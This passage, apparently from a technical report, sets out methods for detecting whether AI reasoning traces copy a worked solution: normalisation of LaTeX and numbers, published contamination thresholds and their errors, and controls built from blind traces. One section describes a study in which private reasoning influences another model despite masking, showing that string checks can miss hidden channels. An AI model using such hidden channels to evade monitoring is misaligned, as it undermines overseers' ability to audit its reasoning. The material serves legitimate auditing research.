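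Alsubhi and colleagues mention another method, character detection matching, which compares images of the two formulas. It ignores differences in LaTeX that don't affect the displayed formula, but it still counts renamed variables and reordered terms as differences. None of these methods matches a formula to its description in words, so an auditor would need a program or model that translates between the two.

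Trees and renaming also produce more accidental matches, because people who solve a problem separately often reach the same formula in slightly different forms. The token rules are a better default for most traces, with trees as a second check when the solution is mostly algebra.

### Three ways to treat numbers

A program can put numbers in a single format without changing their values. *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does this to convert worked solutions into traces with calculator calls. Its program deletes commas and any final decimal point, then reads the result as a decimal number. It writes whole numbers without a decimal part and removes unnecessary zeros from the rest, so "1,200.0" becomes "1200" and "8.500" becomes "8.5".

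They applied these rules to answers and calculation results, where each string was known to be one number. In running text, "1,200" might instead be two list items or the coordinates of a point. It is safest to delete commas in prose only when they separate groups of three digits, and to leave commas inside brackets alone. Texts in other languages may also need a rule for digits. Alsubhi and colleagues converted Eastern Arabic digits to 0–9 for some scores, but separately checked whether the original digits had survived.

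Leaving numbers as written is the strictest choice. It avoids the comma problem but misses copies where the model changed only the format.

The loosest choice is to replace every number with the same placeholder. This can reveal a copied solution with changed numbers. Suppose a model solves the running example for n up to 300 while it can see the solution for n up to 100:

| Text | Second sentence without dollar signs |
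|---|---|
| Solution | `Each case gives 33 values of n up to 100, so the answer is 33+33=66.` |
| Trace | `Each case gives 100 values of n up to 300, so the answer is 100+100=200.` |
| Both, with placeholders | `Each case gives N values of n up to N, so the answer is N+N=N.` |

The longest shared run rises from five words to all 15. But `N+N=N` also matches `12+7=19` and every other sum of two numbers. If the program replaces exponents too, n² matches n³.

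*SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that tolerates differences in wording, lists benchmark problems that only this kind of search flagged. One problem is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. In the matching text, the sum is 139 and the difference is 19. The match is listed as "template leakage", which is a reasonable concern for a benchmark. But such a match is weak evidence that a trace copied a particular solution, because thousands of textbook exercises follow that template.

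*MathShikkha* (Ali and Hossain, 2026) reports the opposite error, a false match. Ali and Hossain compared 435 test problems in Bangla with 1,030 training problems and found no exact or near duplicates. After they replaced numbers and variables with placeholders, one pair was similar enough to flag, but the two problems shared only standard phrasing. One was about least common multiples and the other about greatest common divisors.

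Numbered placeholders reduce such errors. If the first distinct number in a passage becomes N1, the next N2 and so on, `33+33=66` becomes `N1+N1=N2`, while `12+7=19` becomes `N1+N2=N3`. The two second sentences above would still match, because their numbers repeat in the same pattern.

The best default for an audit is to unify formats but keep exact values. A search with placeholders instead of values can find more candidates, but its matches are weaker evidence, so they should have a separate score.

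### Digits as tokens

Some model vocabularies split numbers into single digits, and Alsubhi and colleagues did the same. This changes how much text an n-gram covers. The sum `33+33=66` is one token if words are the tokens, five if each number and symbol is a token, and eight if each digit and symbol is. In the last case, two texts that have only this sum in common share an 8-gram.

Long numbers have a bigger effect. If each digit and the decimal point is a separate token, π to 14 decimal places is 16 tokens long. Two traces that both contain it share nine 8-grams and four 13-grams, even if they have nothing else in common. If the whole number is one token, it can't produce a match by itself.

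Other vocabularies group up to three digits into one token, usually from the left. They split 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, but 1,234,567 into 1, 234 and 567 with commas between them. The two spellings share no digit group, so the program has to put numbers in one format before it splits the text. It can treat each complete number as one token to keep n-gram counts comparable between texts with long and short numbers.

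### Rules in current pipelines

Before it deletes stop words, *MixtureVitae* applies NFKC and converts everything to lower case. These rules suit ordinary web text better than mathematics.

In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) treat formal and informal mathematics differently. For Lean, they delete comments and proofs, normalise Unicode characters and hide the theorem's name. For problems in ordinary language, they use "Unicode and math-aware normalization" but don't list its rules. The complete problem statement then has to match exactly, and a human reviews approximate matches. They found 29 of their 2,137 evaluation problems in the training data.

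Strong normalisation is safer when the whole statement must match. Two different problems may share a formula after normalisation, but they are unlikely to have every other word in common. A rule that flags any shared 8-gram could flag them for the formula alone, so it needs gentler normalisation.

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centric models, shows that the right rules depend on the language. Arabic writers may leave out vowel marks, use different forms of the letters alef and ya, or stretch a word with a decorative stroke called a tatweel. Before searching the training data for benchmark questions, the developers removed these differences from both.

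Normalising only one of the two texts being compared can be worse than normalising neither. In an earlier step, the *Jais 3* developers filtered out documents with too few common Arabic words. Their word list had no vowel marks, so the filter rejected 56% of a collection of hadith (sayings of the Prophet Muhammad) written with vowel marks.

It can be hard to predict how much a rule matters. Alsubhi and colleagues ranked ten systems that read text from page images, then repeated the ranking with four other sets of rules, including one that ignored punctuation. The rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. But their strict checks on mathematics found wrong variables and rewritten digits on pages with nearly perfect scores. An auditor can score traces under two or three sets of rules and read the traces whose results change.

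### Keeping a map to the original text

The program should normalise a copy of the text and leave the original unchanged, as *Jais 3* does for its quality filter. A reviewer needs to see what the model wrote, because the normalised text may hide the difference that makes a match false. The program should also store each token's position in the original text.

Take `n\left(n+1\right)`, which has 17 characters. Counting from 0, with each end position just after the token's last character, the map is:

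| Normalised token | Start in original | End in original |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0 | 1 |
| `(` | 6 | 7 |
| `n` | 7 | 8 |
| `+` | 8 | 9 |
| `1` | 9 | 10 |
| `)` | 16 | 17 |

If all six tokens match, the program highlights everything from the start of the first token to the end of the last, which is characters 0 to 17. That range includes the deleted commands, so the reviewer sees the complete original formula.

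When one piece of text becomes several tokens, they all point to the same place in the original. For example, "it" and "is" both point to "it's". After a formula's terms are sorted, its tokens are no longer in their original order, so the map should point to the whole formula. Dixit and colleagues similarly recorded where each calculation began and ended in the original solution.

### Separate scores for prose and formulas

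The solution in the running example has 41 words, nine of which are formulas or numbers in dollar signs. If the program splits those nine into symbols and digits, they become 32 tokens, as many as there are ordinary words. Formulas then make up half of the tokens instead of 22%, so a single score depends heavily on them.

Alsubhi and colleagues scored prose and equations separately on Arabic pages and then averaged the two. Reporting both scores is more useful for finding copied text. In the table below, formula coverage counts symbols inside shared runs of at least eight symbols, and prose coverage counts words inside shared runs of at least four tokens. In the prose, one marker replaces each formula or number. The marker can continue a run but doesn't count towards the score. The program also expanded contractions.

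| Line | Formula coverage | Prose coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 38% | 66% |
| Copied with small edits | 38% | 53% |
| Independently derived | 38% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 0% | 0% |

Three of the lines contain the same factorisation, so the formula score can't distinguish the copied lines from the independent one, but the prose score can. If a solution is almost entirely equations, however, it has few words to compare, and an auditor would have to rely on the formula score and on how often blind traces contain the same equations.

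## Where do the 13-word and 50-character rules come from, and what does each miss?

Once both texts are normalised, an auditor has to decide how much overlap counts as copying. The thresholds an auditor is most likely to borrow, 13 words and 50 characters, come from research on benchmark contamination. OpenAI introduced the 13-word threshold with GPT-3 in 2020 and the 50-character threshold with GPT-4 in 2023. It used both to check whether test questions had appeared in a model's training data, which is a different problem from finding a worked solution in a trace.

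### GPT-3: between 8 and 13 words

OpenAI started with 8-grams. In 2019, it measured what share of the 8-grams in several common test sets also occurred in GPT-2's training data, and the average was 3.2%. The average overlap between the same test sets and their own official training sets was higher, at 5.9%, so an overlap of a few percent was not a concern.

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), contains two separate rules, one of which was used to clean the training data. The program compared words in lower case, without punctuation. When a training document shared a 13-gram with a test set, the program cut out the match and a 200-character window around it. It then discarded any remaining piece shorter than 200 characters, or the whole document if the cuts had split it into more than 10 pieces. An earlier version deleted a document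 after a single match, which removed too many books. For example, it would delete a whole novel if a test set based on Wikipedia quoted one line of it. The program also ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than 10 training documents, because most of these were common cultural phrases or legal boilerplate.

The other rule measured how many test questions the training data contained. For each benchmark, the researchers based n on the word count of the example at the 5th percentile of length, so that nearly all examples were long enough to contain an n-gram. They set a minimum of 8 on ordinary tasks, because shorter n-grams produced spurious matches, and a maximum of 13 for performance reasons. A question that shared any n-gram with the training data counted as dirty.

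So 13 was a limit set by computing constraints, not a length at which the researchers had found that matches become convincing. Singh and colleagues later found that values above 8 missed contamination on almost every benchmark they tested.

Neither rule worked entirely as intended. The measurement flagged over 90% of the examples in three reading tests (QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP). In every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers about it. The measurement also revealed a bug that had stopped the cleaning program from working on long documents, but by then retraining the model would have cost too much.

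In the running example, GPT-3's way of counting words drops the dollar signs, so the "6" in the lightly edited line also matches. The longest shared run grows from seven words to eight ("always even so it is divisible by 6"). The measurement rule would flag this line at n = 8 but not at n = 9.

### PaLM and Llama 2: how much of the question matches?

Google's PaLM paper (2022) counted a question as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. It used this rule to split benchmarks into contaminated and clean questions and compare the model's scores. One stock phrase can't make a question contaminated under this rule, but a large partial copy can pass as clean. The copied line in the running example repeats the solution's entire first sentence but contains only 56% of the solution's 8-grams.

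Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) used token coverage, the percentage of a question's model tokens that are contaminated. A token is contaminated if it lies in a stretch of more than 10 tokens that matches the training text. The stretch may differ from the training text in up to four positions, but not in its first 10 tokens or at its end. Meta then compared the model's scores on questions below and above each of two cut-offs, 20% and 80%. Questions below 20% were very probably clean, and those at 80% or more were very probably contaminated. A question at 50% falls into neither category.

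The copied line has 63% coverage when counted in words, so it falls in the undecided middle. The edited line scores zero because it has no exact run long enough to start a match, so the four permitted differences never apply.

Meta also noticed that short matches from many unrelated documents can add up to high coverage, even though the matched passages never appeared together in the training data. It therefore repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens.

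### GPT-4: three random strings of 50 characters

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the model's scores on professional and academic exams. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model had scored higher because it had seen some of the questions in training. For each exam, OpenAI removed the questions its rule flagged, scored the model again and reported the lower of the two scores.

The 50-character rule first deletes everything except letters and digits from the questions and the training data. It then picks three 50-character strings at random from each question and flags the question if any of them occurs in the training data. If a question has fewer than 50 characters, the rule searches for the whole question.

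Sampling makes the result partly a matter of luck. If a share q of a question's strings occurs in the training data, the probability of flagging it is

$$
P = 1-(1-q)^3 .
$$

This is 27% at q = 10%, 49% at q = 20% (1 − 0.8³), and 88% at q = 50%. A question with a fifth of its strings matched is therefore slightly more likely to pass than to fail, and a second run with new strings may reverse the result.

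Copied text can make up more than a fifth of a question even when only a fifth of the question's 50-character strings match. A 449-character question contains 400 overlapping 50-character strings. One copied run of 129 characters contains 80 of them, which is 20% of the strings but 29% of the question.

The solution in the running example has 151 letters and digits, so it contains 102 overlapping 50-character strings. Of these, 52 fall within the copied sentence, which gives the rule an 88% chance of flagging the copied line. The rule cannot flag the edited line, because its longest match, "productoftwoconsecutiveintegersit", is only 33 characters. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences can hide a match.

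Mathematics causes the opposite error, because formulas use up characters quickly. In LaTeX, the quadratic formula, `x=\frac{-b\pm\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}`, has 32 characters. Putting "By the quadratic formula," and a space before it brings the total to 58, which is over the 50-character threshold. Two people who solve the same equation separately could easily both write that.

Deleting symbols, as OpenAI did, gives some protection. This shortens the formula to the 19 characters `xfracbpmsqrtb24ac2a`, and the total to 40. But "By the quadratic formula, the roots are" followed by the formula still has 51 characters, enough for a 50-character match.

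### Qwen2.5: 13 tokens with gaps between them

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) keeps the number 13 but no longer requires the tokens to be adjacent. Its rule removes a training text if the longest common subsequence with a test question has at least 13 tokens and covers at least 60% of the shorter text. For Qwen2.5-Math, a related family of models, the developers looked for 13-grams and added a similar 60% condition to account for common mathematical expressions.

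Requiring both conditions makes the rule more conservative than the one in *OpenThoughts*, which flags a question if it has either a shared 13-gram or a similarity of 75%.

The 60% condition works when both texts are about the same length. In an audit, the shorter text is nearly always the solution, so the condition has the usual weakness of the longest common subsequence. The rule would miss the edited line in the running example, which scores 49%, but might flag a long blind trace.

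### Checking a string at every word

A more recent rule removes the luck from GPT-4's method. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and used it to look for questions from 24 benchmarks. They took the 50-character string that starts at each word of a question, and calculated the share of these strings that occurred at least once in the corpus:

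$$
\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings found in the corpus}}{\text{number of strings in the question}}.
$$

The cut-offs come from Llama 2. A question is clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% and dirty from 80%. Llama 2 counted tokens and tolerated some differences, but here a string has to match exactly, including capital letters, so the percentages mean something different. One changed character stops every string that contains it from matching, so an edit every 50 characters is enough to take a question from 100% to zero.

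In the running example, the solution contains 31 strings of 50 characters that start at the beginning of a word, and 17 of them lie inside the copied sentence. The copied line therefore scores 55%, which counts as "suspicious". The edited line scores zero because its longest match is only 40 characters.

In one corpus, the researchers found that 40.1% of the SQuAD passages they checked were dirty, as were 27.7% of the MMLU questions. For reading tests such as SQuAD, they checked the passages instead of the questions. They then asked a language model to sort the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. Depending on the corpus, 1–3% were false positives, which occurred with very short questions. "Where do you buy vegetables?" has only 28 characters, and it matched a line in an unrelated dialogue. In another 11–30%, the matching document contained the question but not the correct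 answer.

### Giving unusual n-grams more weight

The rules so far give common phrases full weight, apart from GPT-3's cleaning rule, which skipped n-grams found in more than 10 documents. The decon tool described in *Olmo 3* weights n-grams by inverse document frequency (IDF), a standard measure of rarity. In its usual form, IDF turns containment into

$$
C_{\text{IDF}}=\frac{\sum_{g\in G(R)\cap G(T)}\log(N/d_g)}{\sum_{g\in G(R)}\log(N/d_g)},
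$$

where N is the number of texts in some reference collection and d_g is the number of those texts that contain the n-gram g. If every n-gram were equally common, this would be ordinary containment.

If the collection is the 5,319 solutions in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics data, an n-gram that occurs in 2,000 of them has a weight of 0.98 (using natural logarithms), and one that occurs in a single solution has a weight of 8.58. Suppose a solution has ten such n-grams, four common and six unique. A trace that contains only the four common ones and a trace that contains only four of the unique ones both have a containment of 40%, but their weighted scores are 7% and 62% respectively.

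Decon's default is to report a match at a weighted score of 0.8 or more. The developers of *Jais 3* kept that value when they searched their training data with 8-grams of model tokens, but they changed how often the tool samples the text. By default it tests only every tenth n-gram. Testing every m-th n-gram is certain to find a matching stretch of ℓ tokens only if m is no larger than the number of n-grams in the stretch:

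$$
m \le \ell - n + 1 .
$$

With n = 8 and m = 10, the test is certain to find a stretch only if it has at least 17 tokens, and 7.61% of the developers' benchmark entries were shorter than that. They tested every third n-gram instead, which is certain to find any stretch of at least 10 tokens. For one trace and one solution, a program can test every n-gram.

Weighting and a high threshold were not enough to make the results reliable. In the main scan for *Jais 3*, 111,089 lines of training data matched a benchmark. Of these, 95,400 (86%) matched only text that is not evidence of contamination, such as Quranic verses, hadith and standard instructions. One such item matched 11,485 documents. Weighting can't prevent these matches if a verse is rare in the collection used to calculate the weights.

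A frequency limit is a cruder way to treat common text. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's NeMo Curator software to compare web documents with benchmarks by matching n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens. The software removes a document only if the matching n-grams occur fewer than 10 times in the corpus. This is similar to GPT-3's exception for common phrases, and it has the same weakness, because a test question reposted on enough websites is treated as boilerplate.

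The rule flagged 34,969 of about 155 million documents. To test whether these documents affected benchmark performance, Idahl and colleagues trained one small model with them and one without, on 100 billion tokens each. Neither model did consistently better across five benchmarks.

### Minimum lengths and model judges

In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu and colleagues require the whole problem to match. They also set minimum lengths, because short or generic statements can match by accident. A natural-language problem needs at least 12 content tokens, and a Lean theorem needs at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. When a problem matches, they remove the entire training example and any repeated copies.

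In an audit, these minimums would miss most one-line hints, and requiring a complete match would miss every trace that copies only part of a solution.

Another approach is to search loosely and let a language model decide which matches are real. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* compares n-gram matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. N-gram matching found none of the questions from a cybersecurity test in Alpaca, a general training set. Embeddings found supposed matches for 33.2% of the questions, which fell to 2.2% after a model checked the matches.

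The methods gave much closer results on a training set built from the questions of another cybersecurity test. N-grams flagged 79% of that test's questions, and embeddings followed by a model judge flagged 75%. The judge was therefore most useful where the search had been too loose. It can also read a trace and a solution together, but it only helps with the pairs that the search passes on.

### The rules side by side

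The last two columns give the most important errors for someone who might use the rule on reasoning traces.

| Rule | Unit | Cut-off | Purpose | What it misses | What it flags wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, cleaning | 13 words | Any match, unless it occurs in more than 10 documents | Clean training data | Text with frequent small edits; widely reposted questions | Quotations |
| GPT-3, measurement | 8 to 13 words | Any match | Count affected test questions | Text with an edit in every n words | Background passages; restated problems |
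| PaLM | 8-grams | 70% of the question's n-grams | Compare scores on clean and affected questions | Copies of one part | Questions made of stock phrases |
| Llama 2 | Model tokens in matches longer than 10 | Clean below 20%, dirty from 80% | Compare scores on clean and affected questions | Edited text with no long exact run | Fragments from unrelated documents |
| GPT-4 | 50 letters and digits | Any of three random strings | Recalculate exam scores | About half of questions with 20% of strings matched | Standard formulas with a few words |
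| Qwen2.5 | Tokens in the same order, gaps allowed | 13 tokens and 60% of the shorter text | Clean training data | Copies of one part | Short texts compared with very long ones |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | 50 characters, from each word | Clean below 20%, dirty from 80% | Publish contamination rates | Text with an edit every 50 characters | Very short questions |
| Decon, as used for *Jais 3* | 8 model tokens, weighted by rarity | 0.8 | Clean training data | Copies of one part | Scripture and standard instructions |
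| Idahl and colleagues | 8- to 13-grams | A match that occurs fewer than 10 times | Clean training data | Widely reposted questions | Rare quotations |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole problem statement | Exact match of at least 12 content tokens (20 tokens and 80 characters in Lean) | Clean training data | Partial, reworded or very short copies | Standard exercises that different authors word identically |

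### Why the numbers don't carry over

Every rule in the table is used to find a short question in a huge corpus. An audit of reasoning traces usually compares one solution with one long trace about the same problem.

The longest match expected by chance grows with the amount of text searched. GPT-3's training data had roughly 500 billion tokens. If any two tokens match with a probability of 5%, Arratia and Waterman's formula gives an expected longest chance match of 10.3 tokens between a 50-token question and that corpus, compared with 5.4 tokens between a 500-token solution and a 20,000-token trace. A 13-gram is therefore only a little longer than the longest chance match expected in the corpus, but more than twice as long as the one expected in the trace.

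The question in the running example has exactly 13 words when its formula is written as `$n^2+n$`. A website that contains those 13 words in a row almost certainly contains the test question. But a solution and a trace may both contain them because each began by restating the problem, so that match is no evidence that the trace reproduces the solution.

Rarity weights can make this worse. Few of the 5,319 solutions are likely to contain the phrase "`$3$` divides `$n$` or `$n+1$`", so it would get nearly the highest possible weight, even though someone solving the problem independently could easily write it. The relevant measure is how rare a phrase is among blind traces for the same problem, which can't be determined from a general collection of solutions.

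The percentage cut-offs don't transfer well to worked solutions either. Half a test question is often of little use to a model, so it makes sense for a contamination rule to require a match with most of the question. But a model may need to copy only the one difficult step of a worked solution. If the solution has ten steps of equal length, that step is 10% of the text, far below the cut-offs of 60%, 70% and 80%.

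An overlap rule that works poorly on web text can still be useful for auditing reasoning traces, because copying may be common in traces written with access to a solution. Contaminated documents are rare in web text, where Idahl and colleagues' rule flagged about 0.02% of documents. A hypothetical rule might catch 90% of copies and wrongly flag 1% of everything else. If one web document in 10,000 is contaminated, fewer than 1% of that rule's flags are correct. If one trace in five contains copied text, 96% are correct. This comparison assumes that the rate of false alarms is the same for both, but shared problem wording tends to raise it in traces.

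Mistakes also have different consequences. A developer who wrongly removes a web page still has millions of similar pages, but a correct trace for a hard problem may have taken fifty attempts to produce. A false match could also lead an auditor to claim publicly that a dataset contains copied solutions when it doesn't.

### One threshold, very different results

Even in decontamination, the same threshold can work on one dataset and fail on another. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss Apertus models' fine-tuning data was checked against 595 benchmarks using n-gram matching. The developers kept the similarity threshold of 0.5 from the previous version.

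The filter removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.41%) in EuroBlocks, a multilingual collection. Almost all of the removed examples were unrelated to any benchmark. EuroBlocks accounted for a third of everything the filter removed from the text data. SmolTalk2's multilingual collection lost only 0.02% under the same threshold.

The filter also removed 6.68% of a set of instruction-following examples, mostly because their instructions had a similar format to those in IFEval, a test of that skill. In another dataset, PangeaInstruct, it flagged 9,114 examples. The developers read 100 of these and estimated that 71% of all the flagged examples were real translations of benchmark questions.

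Xu, Turki and colleagues kept the threshold anyway, because they preferred losing some clean examples to missing contaminated ones. That was reasonable because they had millions of other examples. In a set of reasoning traces, most wrong removals would probably involve problems with a standard derivation, such as those that need the quadratic formula, leaving too few of them for training. The Apertus developers checked flagged examples from every affected dataset by hand. An auditor can do the same for each type of problem before deleting anything, since an overall removal rate may not reveal a source where nearly every flag is wrong.

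## How much overlap appears without copying, and where should the threshold be set?

The Apertus developers kept a threshold from an earlier version. An auditor can do better by measuring the overlap in traces that copied nothing, then setting the threshold above most of those values.

### Where innocent matches come from

Many traces restate the problem before solving it. *Copy Less, Ground More* measured how much of a trace also occurs in the prompt. With 8,000 tokens of context, the prompt contained 20.0% of the 3-grams in Claude Opus 4.5's traces and 43.7% of those in Qwen3.5-9B's. These prompts were mostly filler text, so a two-line competition problem would produce far fewer matches. But the models differ enough that a threshold set on one may not suit another.

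Stock phrases are a second source of overlap without copying. Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues searched 284,834 research articles, mostly in physics and mathematics, and found 429,258 seven-word sequences that at least four articles by different authors shared. "Can be expressed in terms of the" appeared in 6,541 articles and "first term on the right hand side" in 3,337. Either could appear in a blind trace. Unrelated articles share very little once such phrases are removed. In a later and larger study by Citron and Ginsparg, only about two in every million pairs of articles shared ten or more of the remaining seven-word sequences, and most of those pairs also shared an author.

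Language models also have stock phrases of their own. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto. Overlap also varies with the type of writing. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much of ordinary model output consists of runs of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. Expository writing, which is closer to a worked solution, contained 3 to 10 times as much of this text as creative writing.

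Repetition is even more common when one model solves the same problems many times. In *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (Song, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 traces for problems from AIME 2024, and up to 97% of the 2-grams and 80% of the 4-grams occurred more than once. This count includes repeats within a single trace, so it overstates the overlap between traces. Even so, a shared 4-gram of model tokens is very weak evidence of copying.

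The hardest matches to exclude come from independent derivation, because they can include whole steps of the argument. Here is another possible solution to the running example:

```
Factor $n^2+n$ as $n(n+1)$. One factor is even, so we need $n \equiv 0$ or $2 \pmod 3$, which gives $66$ values.
```

The independently derived line from the earlier table ends with "so I need `$n \equiv 0$ or $2 \pmod 3$`." It shares a run of seven words with this solution, from "need" to `\pmod`. The longest run that the lightly edited copy shares with its source is also seven words, so a threshold on the longest run can't distinguish the two.

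### Overlap when direct copying is impossible

Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, measured overlap in a system that could block access to the source text. One 7-billion-parameter model acted as both proposer and verifier. The proposer reasoned privately and then made a public statement. The verifier read that statement, reasoned privately and replied. The verifier could also read the proposer's private reasoning in the unmasked version, but not in the masked version.

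| Check | Private reasoning visible | Direct access blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw 4-gram overlap | Not measured | 84% |
| Overlap after subtracting shared text | 64% | 54% |
| Planted strings that the verifier repeated | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood swap | 54.4% | 13.6% |

The raw check looked for 4-grams from the proposer's private reasoning in the verifier's text. Its leakage figure was 84% on the masked model, where the verifier had no direct access to that reasoning. Lorup read the matches and found that most were formulas, technical terms, answer options and intermediate facts that both roles had worked out separately.

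Lorup then subtracted every n-gram that appeared in the prompt or in earlier public statements, since both roles had seen that text. This left scores of 64% with access to the private reasoning and 54% without. The score was higher with access, as expected, but a score of 60% would be weak evidence of whether the verifier had seen the private reasoning.

The third check planted random strings or absurd claims in the private reasoning and looked for them in the verifier's text. The verifier never repeated any of them, even when it could read them. A model may ignore nonsense and still use a helpful equation from the same passage, so the absence of planted text doesn't show that the model had no access to a hint.

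### The likelihood-swap test

The fourth check doesn't compare strings at all. It measures whether the verifier's text becomes less likely when different private reasoning replaces the original:

1. Take the verifier's text T and calculate its likelihood after the original private reasoning and public statement.
2. Replace the private reasoning with a block from another sample, called the donor. Leave the public statement and T as they are.
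3. Calculate the likelihood of T again, without generating any new text.

For a context C, the average surprise per token of T is

$$
\ell(C,T)=-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|}\log p(t_i\mid C,t_{<i}),
$$

and the effect of the swap is

$$
\Delta=\ell(C_{\text{swapped}},T)-\ell(C_{\text{original}},T).
$$

A positive Δ means T was more likely after the original reasoning. Δ averaged 0.068 on the unmasked model, so each token was about 7% more likely with the original block than with the donor. On the masked model, Δ averaged 0.022, or about 2%.

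The percentages in the table are the share of tests that showed influence. Lorup defines influence as any Δ above zero, which would put 54.4% only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. But the later runs counted only values above 0.05, and their results are so close to the first masked results that the first test probably used the same cut-off.

A donor of a different length causes a false signal because it shifts the position of every later token, and the model's predictions depend partly on position. Lorup therefore repeated the test with donors of the same length. The published length-matched results are all from masked models, so position may explain part of the 54.4%.

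Even with matched lengths, replacing the proposer's private reasoning affected the verifier in 25.3% of tests, while the reverse rate was 2.0%. The verifier couldn't read the private reasoning, but it could read the public statement. A model calculates its internal values for each word using the text before it, so the values for the public statement carry traces of the private reasoning even when the statement's words stay the same. Larger tests on three versions of the masked model gave rates of 23.6–39.3% in one direction and 2.3–7.0% in the other. When Lorup also blocked the connections from private reasoning to public statements, Δ was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. Δ had to be zero if those connections were the only path, so the result confirms that the influence travelled through them.

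An auditor could run the same test with a worked solution in place of the private reasoning and a suspicious passage in place of T. This requires token probabilities, ideally from the model that wrote the trace. In Lorup's masked model, the mask stays on while the program calculates likelihoods, but in an audit the model can read the solution at that point. Any passage that resembles the solution therefore becomes more likely, even if it came from a blind trace. The auditor has to run the test on blind traces too and look for passages with a much larger Δ than those in the blind traces. The donor should be another solution to the same problem, because a solution to a different problem would make almost any relevant reasoning look influenced.

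### Choosing a control

An auditor can estimate innocent overlap in three ways:

| Comparison | Sources of overlap it includes |
|---|---|
| Blind traces with the solution | Restating the problem, stock phrases, standard formulas and independent derivation |
| The suspicious trace with another problem's solution | Mainly stock phrases |
| The suspicious trace with a second, independent solution to the same problem | Whatever the trace would share with any similar solution to this problem |

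Suppose a trace contains 30% of the solution's 5-grams. It also contains 2% of the 5-grams in a solution to another problem, which leaves 28 points of overlap unexplained. It contains 22% of the 5-grams in a second solution to the same problem, which leaves only 8 points. Blind traces contain an average of 24% of the original solution's 5-grams, which leaves only 6 points.

*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema et al., 2026) shows that using unrelated projects as a control can be misleading. Coding agents rewrote six open-source Python projects with access to the original code. The rewrites kept 47.7% of the originals' recognisable details, such as imported libraries, distinctive strings and numerical settings. Unrelated projects contained only 12.7% of these details, so the details looked like good evidence of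 copying.

One of the researchers also wrote a new program for each project from a description of what it had to do. On a slightly different set of details, these independent programs matched 49.7% of the original and the rewrites matched 44.5%. Some overlap comes from the task itself. Any face-swapping program, for example, needs many of the same libraries. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one independent program per project, and the researcher extended all six after seeing the first results, which changed the direction of the difference for one project. Even so, the comparison with unrelated projects had clearly counted a lot of overlap as copying when it came from the task.

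Similarity of meaning can also be high without copying. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared model responses using embeddings. The median similarity was 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts and 0.70 to 0.72 for responses that answered the same prompt but expressed different ideas.

Blind traces are the best default because they remove only the model's access to the solution. They should come from the same model working on the same problem, with the same settings and, apart from the solution, the same instructions, and be compared with the same solution. Comparing the original trace with a second solution is useful when the auditor has only a published dataset and can't run the model that wrote it. The second solution should use the same method as the first, because an algebraic trace would overlap more with an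 algebraic solution than with a geometric one even if nothing had been copied.

The blind traces used to set the threshold also need to reach the right answer. According to *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026), a worked solution in the prompt raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024 problems from 71.7% to 99.2%. A blind trace that fails may never reach the solution's later steps, so it is less likely to match them. If an auditor compares a dataset of correct traces with a mixture of correct and failed blind traces, the threshold may be too low.

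This requires many attempts on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in fifty attempts, collecting 20 correct blind traces takes about 1,000 attempts. An auditor may have to use blind traces from easier problems of the same type instead, or rely on a second solution.

### When the model has memorised the solution

Blind traces are a poor control if the model memorised the solution in training. The auditor would mistake recited text for overlap that appears without copying, and set the threshold too high.

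A few blind traces in which the model recites the solution can set the threshold too high. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 blind traces and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that 1% of them reach it. If the model recites the solution in 20 of those traces, the ten highest scores will probably all come from recitations. The threshold will then be close to complete overlap, and a trace that copies half of the solution will fall below it.

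The problem is realistic for well-known mathematics benchmarks. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the model completed 54.6% of them word for word. Given the first 40%, it completed 39.2%. The test used only problem statements, so it doesn't show that the model could also reproduce the solutions, but solutions are often published next to the problems.

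An auditor can run the same test on a solution by giving the model the problem and the first 40% of the solution, then comparing its continuation with the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports false positives from this test too, on problems from AIME 2026, which appeared after every model in the study. Given the first 80% of the text, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, because what remained was often easy to predict. A shorter opening leaves more text to predict, which makes an accidental match less likely.

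If the test suggests memorisation, the auditor can take blind traces from another model family. *How Much Is Left Matters* used other families this way to find completions specific to Qwen2.5. The comparison fails if both families trained on the same solution. Newly written problems avoid that risk and can supply a threshold for older problems of the same type.

### Subtracting the problem statement

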